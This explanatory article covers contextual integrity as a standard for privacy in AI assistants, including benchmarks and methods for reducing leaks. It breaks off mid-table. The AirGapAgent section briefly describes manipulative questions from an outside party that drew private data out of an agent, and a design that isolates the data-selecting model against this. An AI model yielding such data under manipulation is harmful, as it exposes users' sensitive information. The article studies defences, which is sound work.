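# Yan Shvartzshnaider on contextual integrity as the test of privacy in AI systems

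## What Shvartzshnaider argues and the theory he relies on

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology at Cornell Tech in New York, proposed in 2004. It defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, meaning flow that follows the norms of the social setting. A hospital, a company or a computer program violates people's privacy when it passes on information about them in a way that breaks those norms. Yan Shvartzshnaider, a computer scientist at York University in Toronto, argues that people should judge privacy in AI systems by this standard.

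In *Position* (2025), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Shvartzshnaider and Vasisht Duddu of the University of Waterloo argue that the more familiar ways to protect privacy are inadequate in a society where information moves everywhere and on a large scale. These are restricting certain types of information, sorting data into classes such as public and private, collecting and sharing as little as possible (data minimization), and controlling who has access. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make the problem harder because people use them at work, at home, in schools and in health care, and for tasks that cross from one of these settings to another. Suppose an assistant reads a patient's test results to book a follow-up appointment. It needs sensitive data, and it should probably pass some of it to the clinic. It would be wrong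 to email the same results to the patient's employer, even though the data is equally sensitive in both cases.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also object that many definitions of privacy are neutral. Under such a definition, one can say that a person has more or less privacy than before, but not whether the change is good or bad. They want a theory that includes the second judgement. Other researchers had already begun to apply contextual integrity to language models by 2025, and much of the paper criticizes how they did it. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reviewed nine such works and found that none applied the whole theory.

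Shvartzshnaider argued for the theory before he worked on AI. He has a doctorate in engineering from the University of Sydney, according to his Lassonde School of Engineering profile. From 2016 he worked at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, whose profile says he was developing a privacy framework from contextual integrity. That year he published a paper with Nissenbaum and others on learning privacy norms by crowdsourcing. In 2018 he sent the US Department of Commerce a comment on *Developing the Administration's Approach to Consumer Privacy*. He wrote that transparency, user controls and security were important, but that companies should go further by adopting privacy as contextual integrity, finding out the norms of the social domains they operate in, and building systems that respect them. His example was the smart home, where a company's privacy settings may not match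 the expectations people bring from family and friends.

The comment came with a report on a symposium that Princeton had hosted that September. Noah Apthorpe, who compiled the report, noted that some projects used the theory's name without its ideas of appropriate flow and social norms. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu later made much the same complaint about language models. The symposium is now held annually under the name PrivaCI, and York University reports that Shvartzshnaider co-organized the eighth, at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign in June 2026. He is a long-standing advocate of the theory, and many other scientists support it. Even a critical article, *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, found "no dissenters" among the scientists who discuss the theory, though it found that they understood it to varying degrees.

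### Contexts, norms and information flows

Nissenbaum developed the theory to deal with surveillance in public. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she discussed cases such as shopper cards, closed-circuit television and biometrics, which she thought the prominent theories of privacy did not answer satisfactorily. Her alternative builds on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of "spheres of justice", which is roughly that society consists of distinct spheres, each with its own standards for who should get what. Nissenbaum applied this idea to information. A patient can expect different things of a doctor than a shopper can expect of a store, so one rule for all personal data would fit neither very well.

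A context, in her vocabulary, is a social sphere of this kind. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu follow the fuller account in her book, *Privacy in Context* (2009), and describe a context by four components:

- roles, such as doctor and patient, or teacher and student
- activities, such as examining a patient or giving a lecture
- norms, which govern acceptable actions and practices
- values, the goals that the context serves, such as well-being and equity

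In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), Nissenbaum warns against confusing a context with a place. Hospitals are associated with health care, but a hospital does not by itself make a context. She had made a similar point about the internet in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011). People bank, worship, shop and look up symptoms online, so "online" is not one context with one set of privacy rules. The same presumably applies to a general-purpose chatbot, because a user may ask it about a rash and then about a tax return, and different norms apply to each question.

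Nissenbaum came to regard the last of the four components, purposes and values, as the most important. In 2019 she wrote that she had not emphasized them enough before, and that they "define the very essence" of a context. Purposes matter because people appeal to them when a norm itself is in doubt.

A privacy norm is an established social expectation about which information flows are appropriate in a context. Nissenbaum prefers the word "norm" to "rule" because rules tend to be explicit and to come from an authority. A norm may be written or unwritten, may or may not be backed by law, and may vary between cultures and over time. For example, coworkers do not ask each other about their salaries, and voters assume that government officials do not know how they voted. But building owners expect tenants to give details of their finances, clients expect lawyers to share their educational credentials,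 and the US tax authority requires people to reveal their earnings. In Nissenbaum's view, these tenants, lawyers and taxpayers do not give up any privacy, because the flows are appropriate.

Stating precisely which flows a norm allows requires a way to describe a flow. Nissenbaum's 2004 article did this fairly coarsely, distinguishing norms of appropriateness, about what information people may or should reveal in a context, from norms of distribution, about where the information may go. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, illustrates norms of appropriateness with medicine, where it is appropriate to share details of one's physical condition but not of one's salary. By the time of her book, Nissenbaum had a finer scheme, which Shvartzshnaider and Duddu state as five parameters. Their example is a patient who gives medical data to a doctor for a check-up.

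| Parameter | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | who passes the information on | patient |
| Recipient | who receives it | doctor |
| Subject | whom it is about | patient |
| Information type | what kind of information it is | medical data |
| Transmission principle | the condition under which it passes | for a medical check-up |

The three people in the scheme (here two, since the patient fills two places) are identified by role, not by name. It matters whether the recipient is acting as a doctor or as a neighbour, even if it is the same person.

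The least familiar parameter is the transmission principle, the condition on which information is passed. Nissenbaum's examples include "in confidence," "with notice," "required by law," "reciprocal" and "sell." Consent is another, which makes the flow depend on the agreement of the subject or of someone else, such as a parent. "For a medical check-up" fits less well, because it gives the purpose of the flow, or the use the doctor will make of the data, more than a condition on passing it. The theory has not settled where purpose and use belong. Anupam Datta, a computer scientist who worked with Nissenbaum on formal versions of the theory, urged her to add use as a separate parameter because it appears so often in US privacy rules for health and finance. In 2019 Nissenbaum wrote that she was "increasingly persuaded." One reason was company takeovers, in which a buyer can acquire data that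 it could not lawfully have received in an ordinary transfer. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu keep to five parameters and put purpose under the transmission principle. Apthorpe had already warned in a symposium report that this parameter might become a catch-all.

The scheme is good at identifying which part of an information flow has changed. Patients accept that a doctor may share their information with a specialist as needed, but Nissenbaum wrote in 2011 that they would be shocked to learn the doctor had sold it to a marketing company. The sender, the subject and the information type could be the same in both cases, but the recipient and the transmission principle differ, which is enough to make the sale a violation.

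### The four tenets

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu condense the theory into four tenets. They take these from the 2019 article, where Nissenbaum calls them theses and builds each on the one before.

1. Privacy is the appropriate flow of information. Secrecy is not the goal, and neither is the protection of particular data types. A patient who tells the emergency services about a serious illness, in confidence, shares very sensitive information and loses no privacy. Nissenbaum thinks that talk of "trading" privacy for security or convenience usually rests on the opposite assumption, that privacy means stopping information from moving.

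2. Appropriate flows conform to privacy norms. The first tenet leaves the word "appropriate" open, and this one fills it in. Because norms keep changing, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu add that an analysis has to work from a snapshot of the norms at a given moment.

3. A description of an information flow needs all five parameters. If one is missing, different people will fill the gap differently, and the analysis will be inconclusive. Nissenbaum is a little more relaxed about this. She allows that a designer may fix a value when the setting makes it safe to do so, as when the subject of a record in a health care system is bound to be the patient.

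4. The contextual integrity heuristic tests whether norms are legitimate. An old norm may be a bad one, and a new practice may break a good norm for good reasons. The heuristic is an ethical assessment on three levels: the interests of the people affected, wider moral and political values, and the purposes of the context.

Nissenbaum writes that her series of theses "allows for stops along the way," so that one may hold the first and reject the rest. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that anyone who claims to evaluate privacy by contextual integrity has to support all four tenets. They do not mind if an engineer borrows the five parameters to check a system against a law or to survey what users like, so long as the engineer does not present the result as privacy in the theory's sense. The two positions are compatible, since Nissenbaum is talking about what a person may believe and Shvartzshnaider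 and Duddu about what a researcher may claim. Still, their demand for all four tenets at once is stronger than anything in the passage they draw on.

### The four steps of an analysis

The tenets are applied in four steps. Doctors' duty to report certain diseases to public health officials is a good example because Nissenbaum discusses it, and so do Shvartzshnaider and Duddu.

The analyst first identifies the information flow. A doctor (sender) tells public health officials (recipient) about a patient's (subject) diagnosis (information type) because the law requires it (transmission principle). The analyst then identifies the established norm, which is that doctors keep what they learn about their patients confidential. Third, the analyst compares the flow with the norm and looks for a breach. Here the flow breaches the norm because the recipient has no part in treating the patient and the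 doctor shares the information under compulsion instead of in confidence. In these three steps the analyst only describes what happens and what people expect to happen, which requires no opinion about the duty to report.

In the fourth, normative step, the analyst applies the heuristic and asks whether the flow is justified even though it breaks the norm. Until then, the breach is only a *prima facie* violation, which stands unless someone shows that the new practice is morally better. Without this step, every departure from custom would be wrong under the theory. Nissenbaum says this would make the theory far too conservative for a world of fast-changing technology, where many new flows may be highly beneficial.

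Her book has a longer version of the procedure, in nine steps, which Internet2, a US consortium that runs a network for universities, reproduces in a set of excerpts. The content is much the same, but the book separates tasks that Shvartzshnaider and Duddu combine, such as naming the context and listing the senders, recipients and subjects. It also uses "heuristic" for the whole procedure, whereas Shvartzshnaider and Duddu use the word only for the ethical assessment at the end.

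### Why privacy is a social good

In a passage of the book that Internet2 also reproduces, Nissenbaum says that the reporting duty seems acceptable because "it supports values of the healthcare context," and not because the interests of others outweigh those of the patient. Her defence differs from the more obvious one, in which the patient loses some privacy and everyone else gains some safety. Preventing contagion is part of what health care is for, so a flow that serves this purpose can be appropriate. In that case, a doctor who reports a diagnosis has not violated the patient's privacy.

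She defends medical confidentiality in the same way. Privacy advocates usually point to the harm exposure does to patients, such as discrimination, embarrassment and lost job opportunities. Nissenbaum agrees that these are good reasons. But someone who relies on them alone has to weigh patients' interests against those of employers who want healthy recruits, marketers with a new drug to sell, and even dating-site users who want healthy partners, and the patients' interests might not prevail. So Nissenbaum adds an argument about health care as a whole, crediting the influence of Priscilla Regan's work on the social value of privacy. Patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors, keep changing doctors, or not seek advice at all, which endangers other people's health as well as their own. Confidentiality therefore benefits even people with nothing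 to hide, because their health depends partly on whether others get proper care.

This is what Shvartzshnaider and Duddu mean when they write that "privacy has a social value" and does not depend on individual preferences. They concede that people may find the reporting duty inappropriate because it compromises their confidentiality. In their view, that reaction shows what people prefer but does not settle whether the flow is legitimate. If developers tuned a medical AI assistant only to what patients say they want, it might refuse to help a clinic file a report that the clinic ought to file.

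The argument depends on agreement about what health care is for, and Nissenbaum admits that the purposes of a context are often its most disputed part. People who agree that medicine should relieve pain, cure disease and prevent contagion still disagree over whether prevention matters more than cure, or whether a longer life for one patient matters more than the average health of the population. The reporting duty is an easy case because almost everyone counts controlling contagious disease among medicine's purposes. A doctor who thought medicine should serve only the patient being treated would reject the duty, and could use the same theory to defend that position.

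## Describing an information flow instead of classifying or minimizing data

The first step of an analysis requires agreement only on who sent what to whom, about whom, and on what terms. People can agree on these facts even if they disagree about what medicine is for.

In an invented example, a user asks an AI assistant to book an appointment with a new doctor. The assistant, which can read the user's files, finds a list of the user's medications and sends it to the clinic with the booking. The table shows this information flow and two variations, each changing one parameter.

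| Parameter | Original flow | New recipient | New condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | assistant acting for the patient | same | same |
| Recipient | clinic that will treat the patient | patient's health insurer | same |
| Subject | patient | same | same |
| Information type | medication list | same | same |
| Transmission principle | in confidence, ahead of the visit | same | for advertising |
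| Likely verdict | appropriate | probably inappropriate | inappropriate |

The list is identical in all three columns. Doctors ask new patients what they take because drugs interact, so the original flow fits what people expect. An insurer may have a claim to some of the same information when it pays for a prescription, but hardly because its customer has booked a visit. If the same clinic gets the list in order to advertise to the patient, it gets it on the wrong terms. These verdicts are guesses about norms that an analyst would still have to check.

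Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) say in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that changing any one of the five parameters could change people's expectation of privacy. Not every change does. If a nurse opens the message instead of the receptionist, the recipient is different but the verdict is probably the same.

### Gaps in the description

"The assistant sent a medication list to the clinic" leaves out whose medications these are and on what terms the clinic received the list. If the list belongs to the user's sister, who mentioned her prescriptions in confidence, the flow is probably wrong. Without these details, nobody can yet match the flow to a norm, so the analysis is what Shvartzshnaider and Duddu call inconclusive, which is a different finding from "inappropriate".

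Some experimental evidence supports filling such gaps before asking a language model for a decision. In *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, Yi and colleagues (2025) used models' explanations of their decisions to identify what was ambiguous in a situation, then supplied the missing context. Precision (the share of positive answers that are correct) rose by up to 13.3%, and recall (the share of cases warranting a positive answer that the model finds) by up to 22.3%.

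A description that identifies the sender only as "the AI agent" is also incomplete, because the phrase names a kind of software and not a role. The same model could book visits for a patient, answer the phone for a clinic and process claims for an insurer, and people would expect different things of it in each job. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu mention the agent without a stated role as a typical simplification in work on language models. The description should at least say that the agent is "acting for the patient", and even that may not be enough. A patient's spouse, secretary and family doctor can all act for the patient, but they are not all equally free to discuss the patient's prescriptions.

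### Public and private data

Classifying data as public or private requires only one of the five parameters, the information type. A medication list is health data, so it is classified as private. A system that withholds all private data would keep the list from the clinic, and the doctor might then prescribe a drug that interacts badly with one the patient already takes.

The dichotomy also fails for ordinary facts, such as the time of an appointment and the public address of a clinic. An assistant that passed both to the patient's employer, or to a former partner whom the patient is avoiding, could do more damage than one that sent the medication list to the wrong doctor.

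Nissenbaum answers the defence that "public is public" in a similar way, by comparing the five parameters before and after a change. Court records were open to anyone before courts put them online, but paper files reach only the few people who go to the courthouse, while online files reach anyone who searches for a name. Her other example is a video camera in a public place, which removes the transmission principle of reciprocity even though the information is the same. Its defenders argue that any passer-by could see the same people, but those people can see a passer-by in return and cannot see the person watching through the camera.

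### Data minimization and consent

Data minimization concerns how much an agent shares. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, 2025), a Meta benchmark for agents that use websites, defines it as using potentially sensitive data only when the agent could not finish the user's task without it.

Whether the medication list passes this test depends on how one words the task. If the task is to book an appointment, the clinic needs only a name and a time, and the assistant should hold back the list, but the list is necessary if the task is to get the patient treated. A strict minimizer would therefore block a flow that most doctors and patients would want, and a looser one would allow it, even though the two don't disagree about privacy.

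Minimization can also permit a small flow that is improper. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) distinguish whether some process requires the information from whether the person asking for it is entitled to receive it, two questions that a test of need tends to merge. In one of their scenarios, a student on an online course is owed a refund, and the billing office needs the student's bank details. A fellow student asks for them instead. The request is small and the refund does require the details, but the fellow student is not entitled to receive them.

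In the experiment, language models played both the person holding the information and the person asking for it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in its standard set-up, the holder always refused when nothing required the information and the other person had no relevant role, and always shared with a rightful recipient who needed it. Leaks were more common when the need was real but the recipient was wrong than when the recipient had a suitable job elsewhere but nothing in the conversation required the data. Because the experiment simulates people, it is only indirect evidence about assistants, but it suggests that a genuine need can make a bad request persuasive. A careful minimizer could catch the case of the fellow student by asking what *this recipient* needs, but it would then be measuring more than the amount of data.

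Consent is one value that the transmission principle can take. Sometimes it is the right one, as when a patient agrees to let a researcher read a medical file. It becomes a rival theory of privacy when people treat it as sufficient for every flow. Nissenbaum calls the "notice and choice" model of websites and apps procedural, because it accepts any practice as long as the company gives notice and lets users refuse. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, although critical of her theory, makes much the same complaint, that companies could use data however they liked if they disclosed it in terms of service that consumers neither read nor understand. If the assistant's terms let it share health information with "partners" and the insurer is a partner, the user's clicking "agree" does not make the flow in the second column of verdicts any more appropriate.

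### ConfAIde and AirGapAgent

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that researchers have often reintroduced these rival tests under the name of contextual integrity. Two well-known systems illustrate this.

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduces ConfAIde, a benchmark that tests whether models can tell what to share and with whom. The easiest questions ask how sensitive people would find a type of information, such as a Social Security number. Harder ones add who collects the information and for what use. The next part has 270 stories in which one person confides a secret to a second, who later has a reason to tell a third. In the last part, the model must turn 20 meeting transcripts into summaries and to-do lists without repeating a secret from the start of the meeting.

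GPT-4's answers correlated with people's at 0.86 for bare information types, but only 0.10 for the stories. Even when told to consider privacy norms, GPT-4 revealed the secret at least once in ten attempts in 22% of the stories, and ChatGPT did so in 93%. Of the meeting summaries, 39% of GPT-4's and 57% of ChatGPT's revealed the secret, while 10% and 27%, respectively, left out information that everyone at the meeting needed. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help.

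Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that ConfAIde measures "private information leakage" and tests whether models can distinguish private from public information, which relies on the same dichotomy. They also object that its short vignettes have three parameters (information type, actor and use) instead of five. In one vignette, a doctor collects information about your health to treat you. The vignette leaves out who gave the doctor the information, and it would matter whether that was you or your employer. The format comes from an earlier survey by Kirsten Martin and Nissenbaum, who deliberately shortened it to make it easier to read and acknowledged that a full application would need all five parameters.

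The criticism is strongest for these vignettes. In one of the transcripts, colleagues discuss Kate's health problems before she arrives and agree to keep the matter between themselves. Kate already knows about her own health, so a summary that mentions it is wrong mainly because the speakers shared the information on a condition. That condition is a transmission principle, although it isn't called one. The longer scenarios therefore contain more of the theory than the labels "private" and "public" suggest. Another weakness is that Mireshghallah and colleagues collected no human judgements for the meetings and decided in advance what the model must not reveal.

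*AirGapAgent*, a 2024 Google paper by Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, splits the assistant into two language models. One reads the user's task and whole profile, and selects the data relevant to the task. The other communicates with the outside party and sees only that selection. Messages from outside never reach the model that selects the data, so a dishonest caller cannot manipulate it into releasing more. If a doctor needs other information, such as details of the patient's lifestyle, the system asks the user to approve the request.

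The researchers tested the design on tasks such as making a doctor's appointment or booking a restaurant table, using 20 synthetic profiles with 26 fields each, including medications, mental health and relationship status. An ordinary agent running on Gemini Ultra protected 94% of the data it should have withheld, but only 45% after a single manipulative question. AirGapAgent protected 97%. This is an impressive security result, and separating the two models is a good idea under any theory of privacy.

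Bagdasarian and colleagues consider how to define privacy norms an open problem, so they use simple "privacy directives" instead, such as "share information that can help with the task," and leave a thorough normative analysis to future work. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu conclude that AirGapAgent treats private information as data irrelevant to the task, which is data minimization. On that reading, the 97% shows how well the system follows a rule about relevance. It doesn't show that the rule matches the norms of health care.

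They do credit AirGapAgent with all five parameters, which seems generous. In its formal set-up, the sender is "the agent" and the transmission principle is always "per request". Because that principle never changes, it cannot distinguish a clinic that wants the medication list for treatment from one that wants it for advertising, unless the clinic mentions advertising in its request.

### Microsoft's work on agents

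Microsoft researchers published two methods in 2025 that use contextual integrity more explicitly. Microsoft's overview of both, *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI*, uses a medical appointment as its example. In the example, the clinic should get the patient's name and any medical history relevant to the visit, but no "unnecessary details" about insurance. This judgement about need is debatable, since many American clinics ask for insurance details when a patient books.

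*Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents PrivacyChecker, the closer of the two methods to the theory. It is a set of instructions that makes a model list every information flow a task would involve, with all five parameters, and answer yes or no to each flow before writing anything. On the PrivacyLens benchmark, GPT-4o leaked sensitive information in 8.32% of cases with PrivacyChecker, down from 33.06% without it. Its helpfulness score fell slightly, from 2.69 to 2.45 out of 3.

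The same study has direct evidence that the description matters. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's descriptions of the flows with correct ones, the leak rate fell further, to 4.26%. But a correct description was often not enough. Of the 36 leaks that remained when DeepSeek-R1 used PrivacyChecker, 18 occurred after the model described the flow correctly but wrongly judged it permissible. In another 11, it judged the flow correctly but leaked the information anyway. It missed the flow in only three. PrivacyChecker goes beyond limiting sharing to what the task needs, since the model is also told to consider relationships and purposes. Its weakness is that the norm comes from the model's existing judgments about what is appropriate.

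The other method trains the model itself. Lan, Inan and colleagues, in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, define contextual integrity as the question of what information is appropriate to share "while carrying out a certain task." Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, a dissertation that includes the work, gives the details. GPT-4 wrote about 700 practice tasks, each with a list of required information and a list of restricted information. For a booking, the required list might be a name, a date and the number of guests, and the restricted list financial details and medical history. The model's reward for an answer in the correct format is

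reward = (share of required items included) − (share of restricted items included).

An answer with all three required items and one of the two restricted ones scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. An empty answer scores 0, so the model isn't rewarded for withholding everything. This scoring improves on crude minimization. Instructions alone cut the leak rate of one small model, Mistral-7B, from 47.9% to 28.8%, but its helpfulness fell from 1.78 to 1.17 because it withheld information the task needed. After training, Microsoft reports, it leaked in 31.1% of cases and its helpfulness rose to 1.84. Another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, leaked about as often after training as before.

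Still, this second method mostly amounts to sharing only what the task needs. The instructions tell the model to sort each attribute by whether sharing it is necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate "for fulfilling the user's request." Each task comes with one of three transmission principles: confidentiality, proportionality or consent. Lan explains confidentiality as not sharing information unrelated to the context, and proportionality as sharing no more than the task warrants. Both are close to data minimization, which therefore fits into the theory as one transmission principle among many, like consent. That is a reasonable place for it, but a data set with only these three principles cannot teach a model about flows that the law requires or about information that someone sold.

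Lan cites Shvartzshnaider and Duddu's criticism and replies that norms may be difficult to encode completely because they vary and change. Lan adds that systems that follow the theory even partially can make agents more trustworthy. This is a fair defence of the engineering, but it does not really answer the complaint about what researchers should call the result.

Some recent work still measures privacy by quantity. *Say Something Else (2026)* introduces contextual integrity as the appropriateness of flows, but then says that an agent must work out "how much information is sufficient" for its goal. Newer test results suggest why quantity is a poor guide. *CIMemories*, a benchmark of assistants that remember their users, includes over 100 facts about each invented user, any of which may be essential for some tasks and inappropriate for others. According to its findings, reprinted in Schneier's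 *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026), leading models revealed up to 69% of the facts they should have withheld. GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompts five times. Instructions to protect privacy led models to share "everything or nothing", which changed how much they shared, but they had trouble distinguishing one flow from another.

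### The case for minimization

None of this makes data minimization a bad rule, and companies covered by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, must follow it even if they prefer Nissenbaum's theory. The GDPR's rule is also more sensible than the one followed by the strict minimizer described above, because it requires data to be adequate for its purpose as well as limited to what is necessary. A clinic could argue on that basis that it should have the medication list.

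Data minimization is also much easier to check. A tester can specify a task, decide which data it requires, and count how often an agent uses other data. Zharmagambetov did this with agents built on GPT-4, Llama-3 and Claude, and found that they were prone to using sensitive information they did not need. A tester checking whether an agent respects the norms of health care would first have to establish what those norms are.

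Minimization also works when nobody knows the norm. If the patient's assistant negotiates with an insurer's assistant, there may be no settled expectation about what the two programs may share. Sending less is then a sensible default, because the insurer cannot misuse a list it never received. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept that such tools are useful, provided that their makers say they were inspired by contextual integrity to minimize or protect data, and do not claim to preserve privacy as the theory defines it. This modest demand would not change AirGapAgent's design or its results.

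### Facts that nobody disclosed

All of these approaches have more difficulty with inference. *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, a student essay (Ogbogu, 2026), describes a test in which researchers gave GPT-4 a Reddit post complaining about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". The model correctly placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns. The writer had told other Reddit users about a bad commute but had not told anyone where they lived.

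The public/private distinction helps little here, since the post was public and contained nothing sensitive. Consent does not help much either. Ogbogu argues that people cannot meaningfully agree to inferences that even a model's developers may not foresee, and that a model may draw them partly from data about other people. Minimization fails less obviously. Suppose a filter lets the clinic's booking service receive the patient's list of medications but blocks the mental health field. If the list includes lithium, a common treatment for bipolar disorder, the service can guess much of what the filter blocked.

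A description with five parameters does somewhat better, at least when the model shares its conclusion. If the assistant infers from shopping receipts that the patient is pregnant and tells the clinic, it creates a new flow with a new information type, "pregnancy", and one can ask whether the assistant should have sent it. If the assistant tells nobody and only starts to recommend different products, it is less clear how to fill in the parameters, because the inferred fact has a subject but arguably no recipient.

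Nissenbaum discussed the problem in 2019, before chatbots were common. She compared data to a food chain in which analysts derive richer data from simpler data. She asked whether the norms for the simpler data also cover what is derived from it, and thought her theory could answer this. She was more worried about the bottom of the chain, which holds only mouse clicks, motion detector signals and bare GPS coordinates. These appear to mean nothing by themselves, so someone describing the flow has no information type to name, and in her words they "escape CI's privacy norms entirely."

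## Finding the norm and judging a flow that breaks it

After describing an information flow, the analyst has to find the norm that applies to it. In medicine this is often easy, because professional codes, statutes and patients' expectations all point to confidentiality. It is harder when a chatbot helping with a job application has access to last month's conversation about a divorce, because people have had little time to form expectations about this kind of flow.

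Shvartzshnaider and Duddu write more about what is not a norm than about how to find one. Most researchers who test language models take their norms from the law or surveys of what people find acceptable. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept neither as ground truth, though they grant that laws can reflect norms and that surveys are a reasonable place to start.

### Law as a substitute

In their clearest example, photographing a stranger on a train may be legal but could still violate the stranger's privacy, because passengers expect others to glance at them but not to keep a picture. Conversely, a receptionist who tells a wife that her husband's appointment has moved may be breaking the clinic's rules, but few couples would object.

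Shvartzshnaider and Duddu compare law to a new technology because both can introduce practices that go against what a community expects. If a statute allowed hospitals to sell patient records, the sales would be lawful but could still be inappropriate. A researcher who equates the norm with the law would miss that possibility.

The law is useful for testing because it is written down and courts have already decided many cases, so a tester can check a model's answers against theirs. Substituting the law for the norm probably does less damage in health care than on the train, because much of health care law codifies what doctors and patients already expected.

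### Surveys as a substitute

Shvartzshnaider once relied more heavily on surveys. In *Learning Privacy Expectations by Crowdsourcing Contextual Informational Norms* (2016), Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues put 1,400 questions about information flows to more than 450 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They took strong majority agreement as the sign of a norm, and encoded the norms in formal logic so that a program could check them for consistency. They described this as discovering norms. In the position paper, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu are more cautious. They say that a survey reveals preferences, which researchers must then investigate further, because a norm that many individuals dislike, such as the duty to report diseases, can still serve a collective good.

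Even as a starting point, a survey is most useful when people roughly agree. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges*, found that people often disagree. They had GPT-5 respond to 90 scenarios from PrivacyLens, a benchmark of everyday tasks that involve sensitive information. Then 94 people in the United States rated five responses each. Their agreement was 0.36 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. By the standard the paper used, anything below 0.67 is low.

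Raters judged separately whether a response respected privacy norms and whether it respected their own preferences. They still disagreed about norms. In 30% of scenarios, at least two people chose opposite ends of the scale on that question. In one scenario, GPT-5 put a temporary password in an email. Two raters accepted this, and others said that nobody should send passwords by email. In another, it included children's names in a message asking a childcare network for advice. Three raters thought this violated norms, and two thought it was fine.

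Norms may still exist despite the low alpha. Raters judged that the response mostly or completely complied with norms in 78% of cases, and when most ratings are favourable, a few dissenters can lower alpha sharply. Some disputes might also disappear with a fuller description, for instance of who at the childcare network reads the messages. But a researcher who averages such ratings and calls the result "the norm" hides a real dispute.

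A language model cannot replace the raters either. Wu and colleagues gave the same survey to five models. The models agreed with one another (0.78) much more than people did, but their ratings correlated only weakly to moderately with people's average ratings. One model, Mistral, found no explicitly sensitive information in a scenario where all five human raters had noticed credit card details.

In a second survey, *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), Tran, Lu and colleagues showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 vignettes each, in which someone obtains the user's ChatGPT conversations. They varied the recipient, its location, the purpose, the topic, whether the user had consented, whether the data was anonymized, and whether identifying details were removed. The average appropriateness rating was low, at 37.6 out of 100. Ratings were about 4 points lower when the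 user had not been told about the collection than when the user had been asked for consent, and about 2 points lower when identifying details remained. Anonymization also made a small difference. Surprisingly, it made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital or a big technology company, or whether the purpose was research or advertising.

If these ratings were the norm, they would count against contextual integrity, which holds that the recipient matters. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to any sharing of their chats, or may care about distinctions that the vignettes did not include. The study's design may also have affected the ratings. Because the researchers combined the factors at random, some respondents had to judge implausible cases, such as a hospital that wanted their chats to fight terrorism. The vignettes also left out the sender, one of the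 five parameters, so respondents could not tell whether OpenAI had passed on the conversations or someone had stolen them. The results are good evidence that users want to be asked first, but weak evidence that they don't care who gets the data.

### Taking a breach through the heuristic

In a hypothetical example, a clinic uses an AI tool that listens to consultations and writes the doctor's notes. The tool's vendor also keeps the transcripts to train its models.

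The clinic (sender) gives the vendor (recipient) everything that was said in the room (information type), under a contract that permits training (transmission principle). The patient is the main subject, but if the patient mentions a brother's drinking, the brother is a subject too. The established norm is that what patients tell doctors stays among the people who care for them. Sending the recording to the vendor for notes probably fits this norm, since it resembles the old practice of having a typist transcribe a doctor's dictation. Keeping the transcript for training does not fit, because the vendor uses the patient's words for its own ends after the notes are finished. This second flow is therefore a *prima facie* violation, which the analyst then evaluates using the heuristic.

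At the first level, the analyst asks who gains and who loses. The vendor gains training data that would be hard to get elsewhere. Doctors may get a more accurate tool, which would also help future patients. The patient in the room gains little from the training and bears the risk that the vendor suffers a breach or that a model later repeats recognizable details about them. The risk is greater for someone with a rare disease, because a few details may identify them even without a name.

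The second level concerns social and political values, such as fairness, democracy and the rule of law. Fairness counts both for and against training on patient recordings. If the vendor uses only recordings from clinics that cannot afford a stricter contract, poorer patients bear the risk for everyone. But if it never uses recordings of patients with strong accents, the tool may keep making mistakes in their notes.

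At the third level, the analyst asks how the flow affects the purposes of health care. Accurate notes serve those purposes. But a patient who knows that a company keeps the transcript may say less about drugs, sex or violence at home, and the doctor may miss something important. The verdict could depend on how many patients would hold back, which is an empirical question.

As described, the flow looks hard to justify, since the vendor could get most of the benefit with less risk to patients. The clinic and the vendor could make it legitimate by changing it. They could remove names and other identifying details, which would change the information type. The clinic could change the transmission principle by asking patients' permission beforehand, treating those who refused just as well, and limiting the vendor's use to improving medical transcription, with no resale and a deletion date. Or the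 clinic could train the model itself, so that the transcript never reached an outside recipient.

Consent alone would not be enough. Nissenbaum argues that notice and consent depend on the false assumption that people can understand everything relevant to their choice when they agree. A patient with chest pain cannot easily assess a vendor's training policy. In her view, substantive norms for the context should first limit what anyone may ask the patient to accept.

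The heuristic has no formula for combining the levels, so two analysts can follow it correctly and reach different conclusions. If patients turned out to speak just as freely as before, one analyst might approve the original flow for the sake of better notes, and another might still reject it as unfair to the patients who supply the data.

### The review of nine papers

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu checked nine papers on language models against the four tenets. The results were poor.

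| Tenet | Papers that met it | Main reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy is appropriate flow | 1 | measured leaks of sensitive data, data minimization or legal compliance instead |
| Appropriate flows conform to norms | 0 | used laws, general directives or people's preferences as norms |
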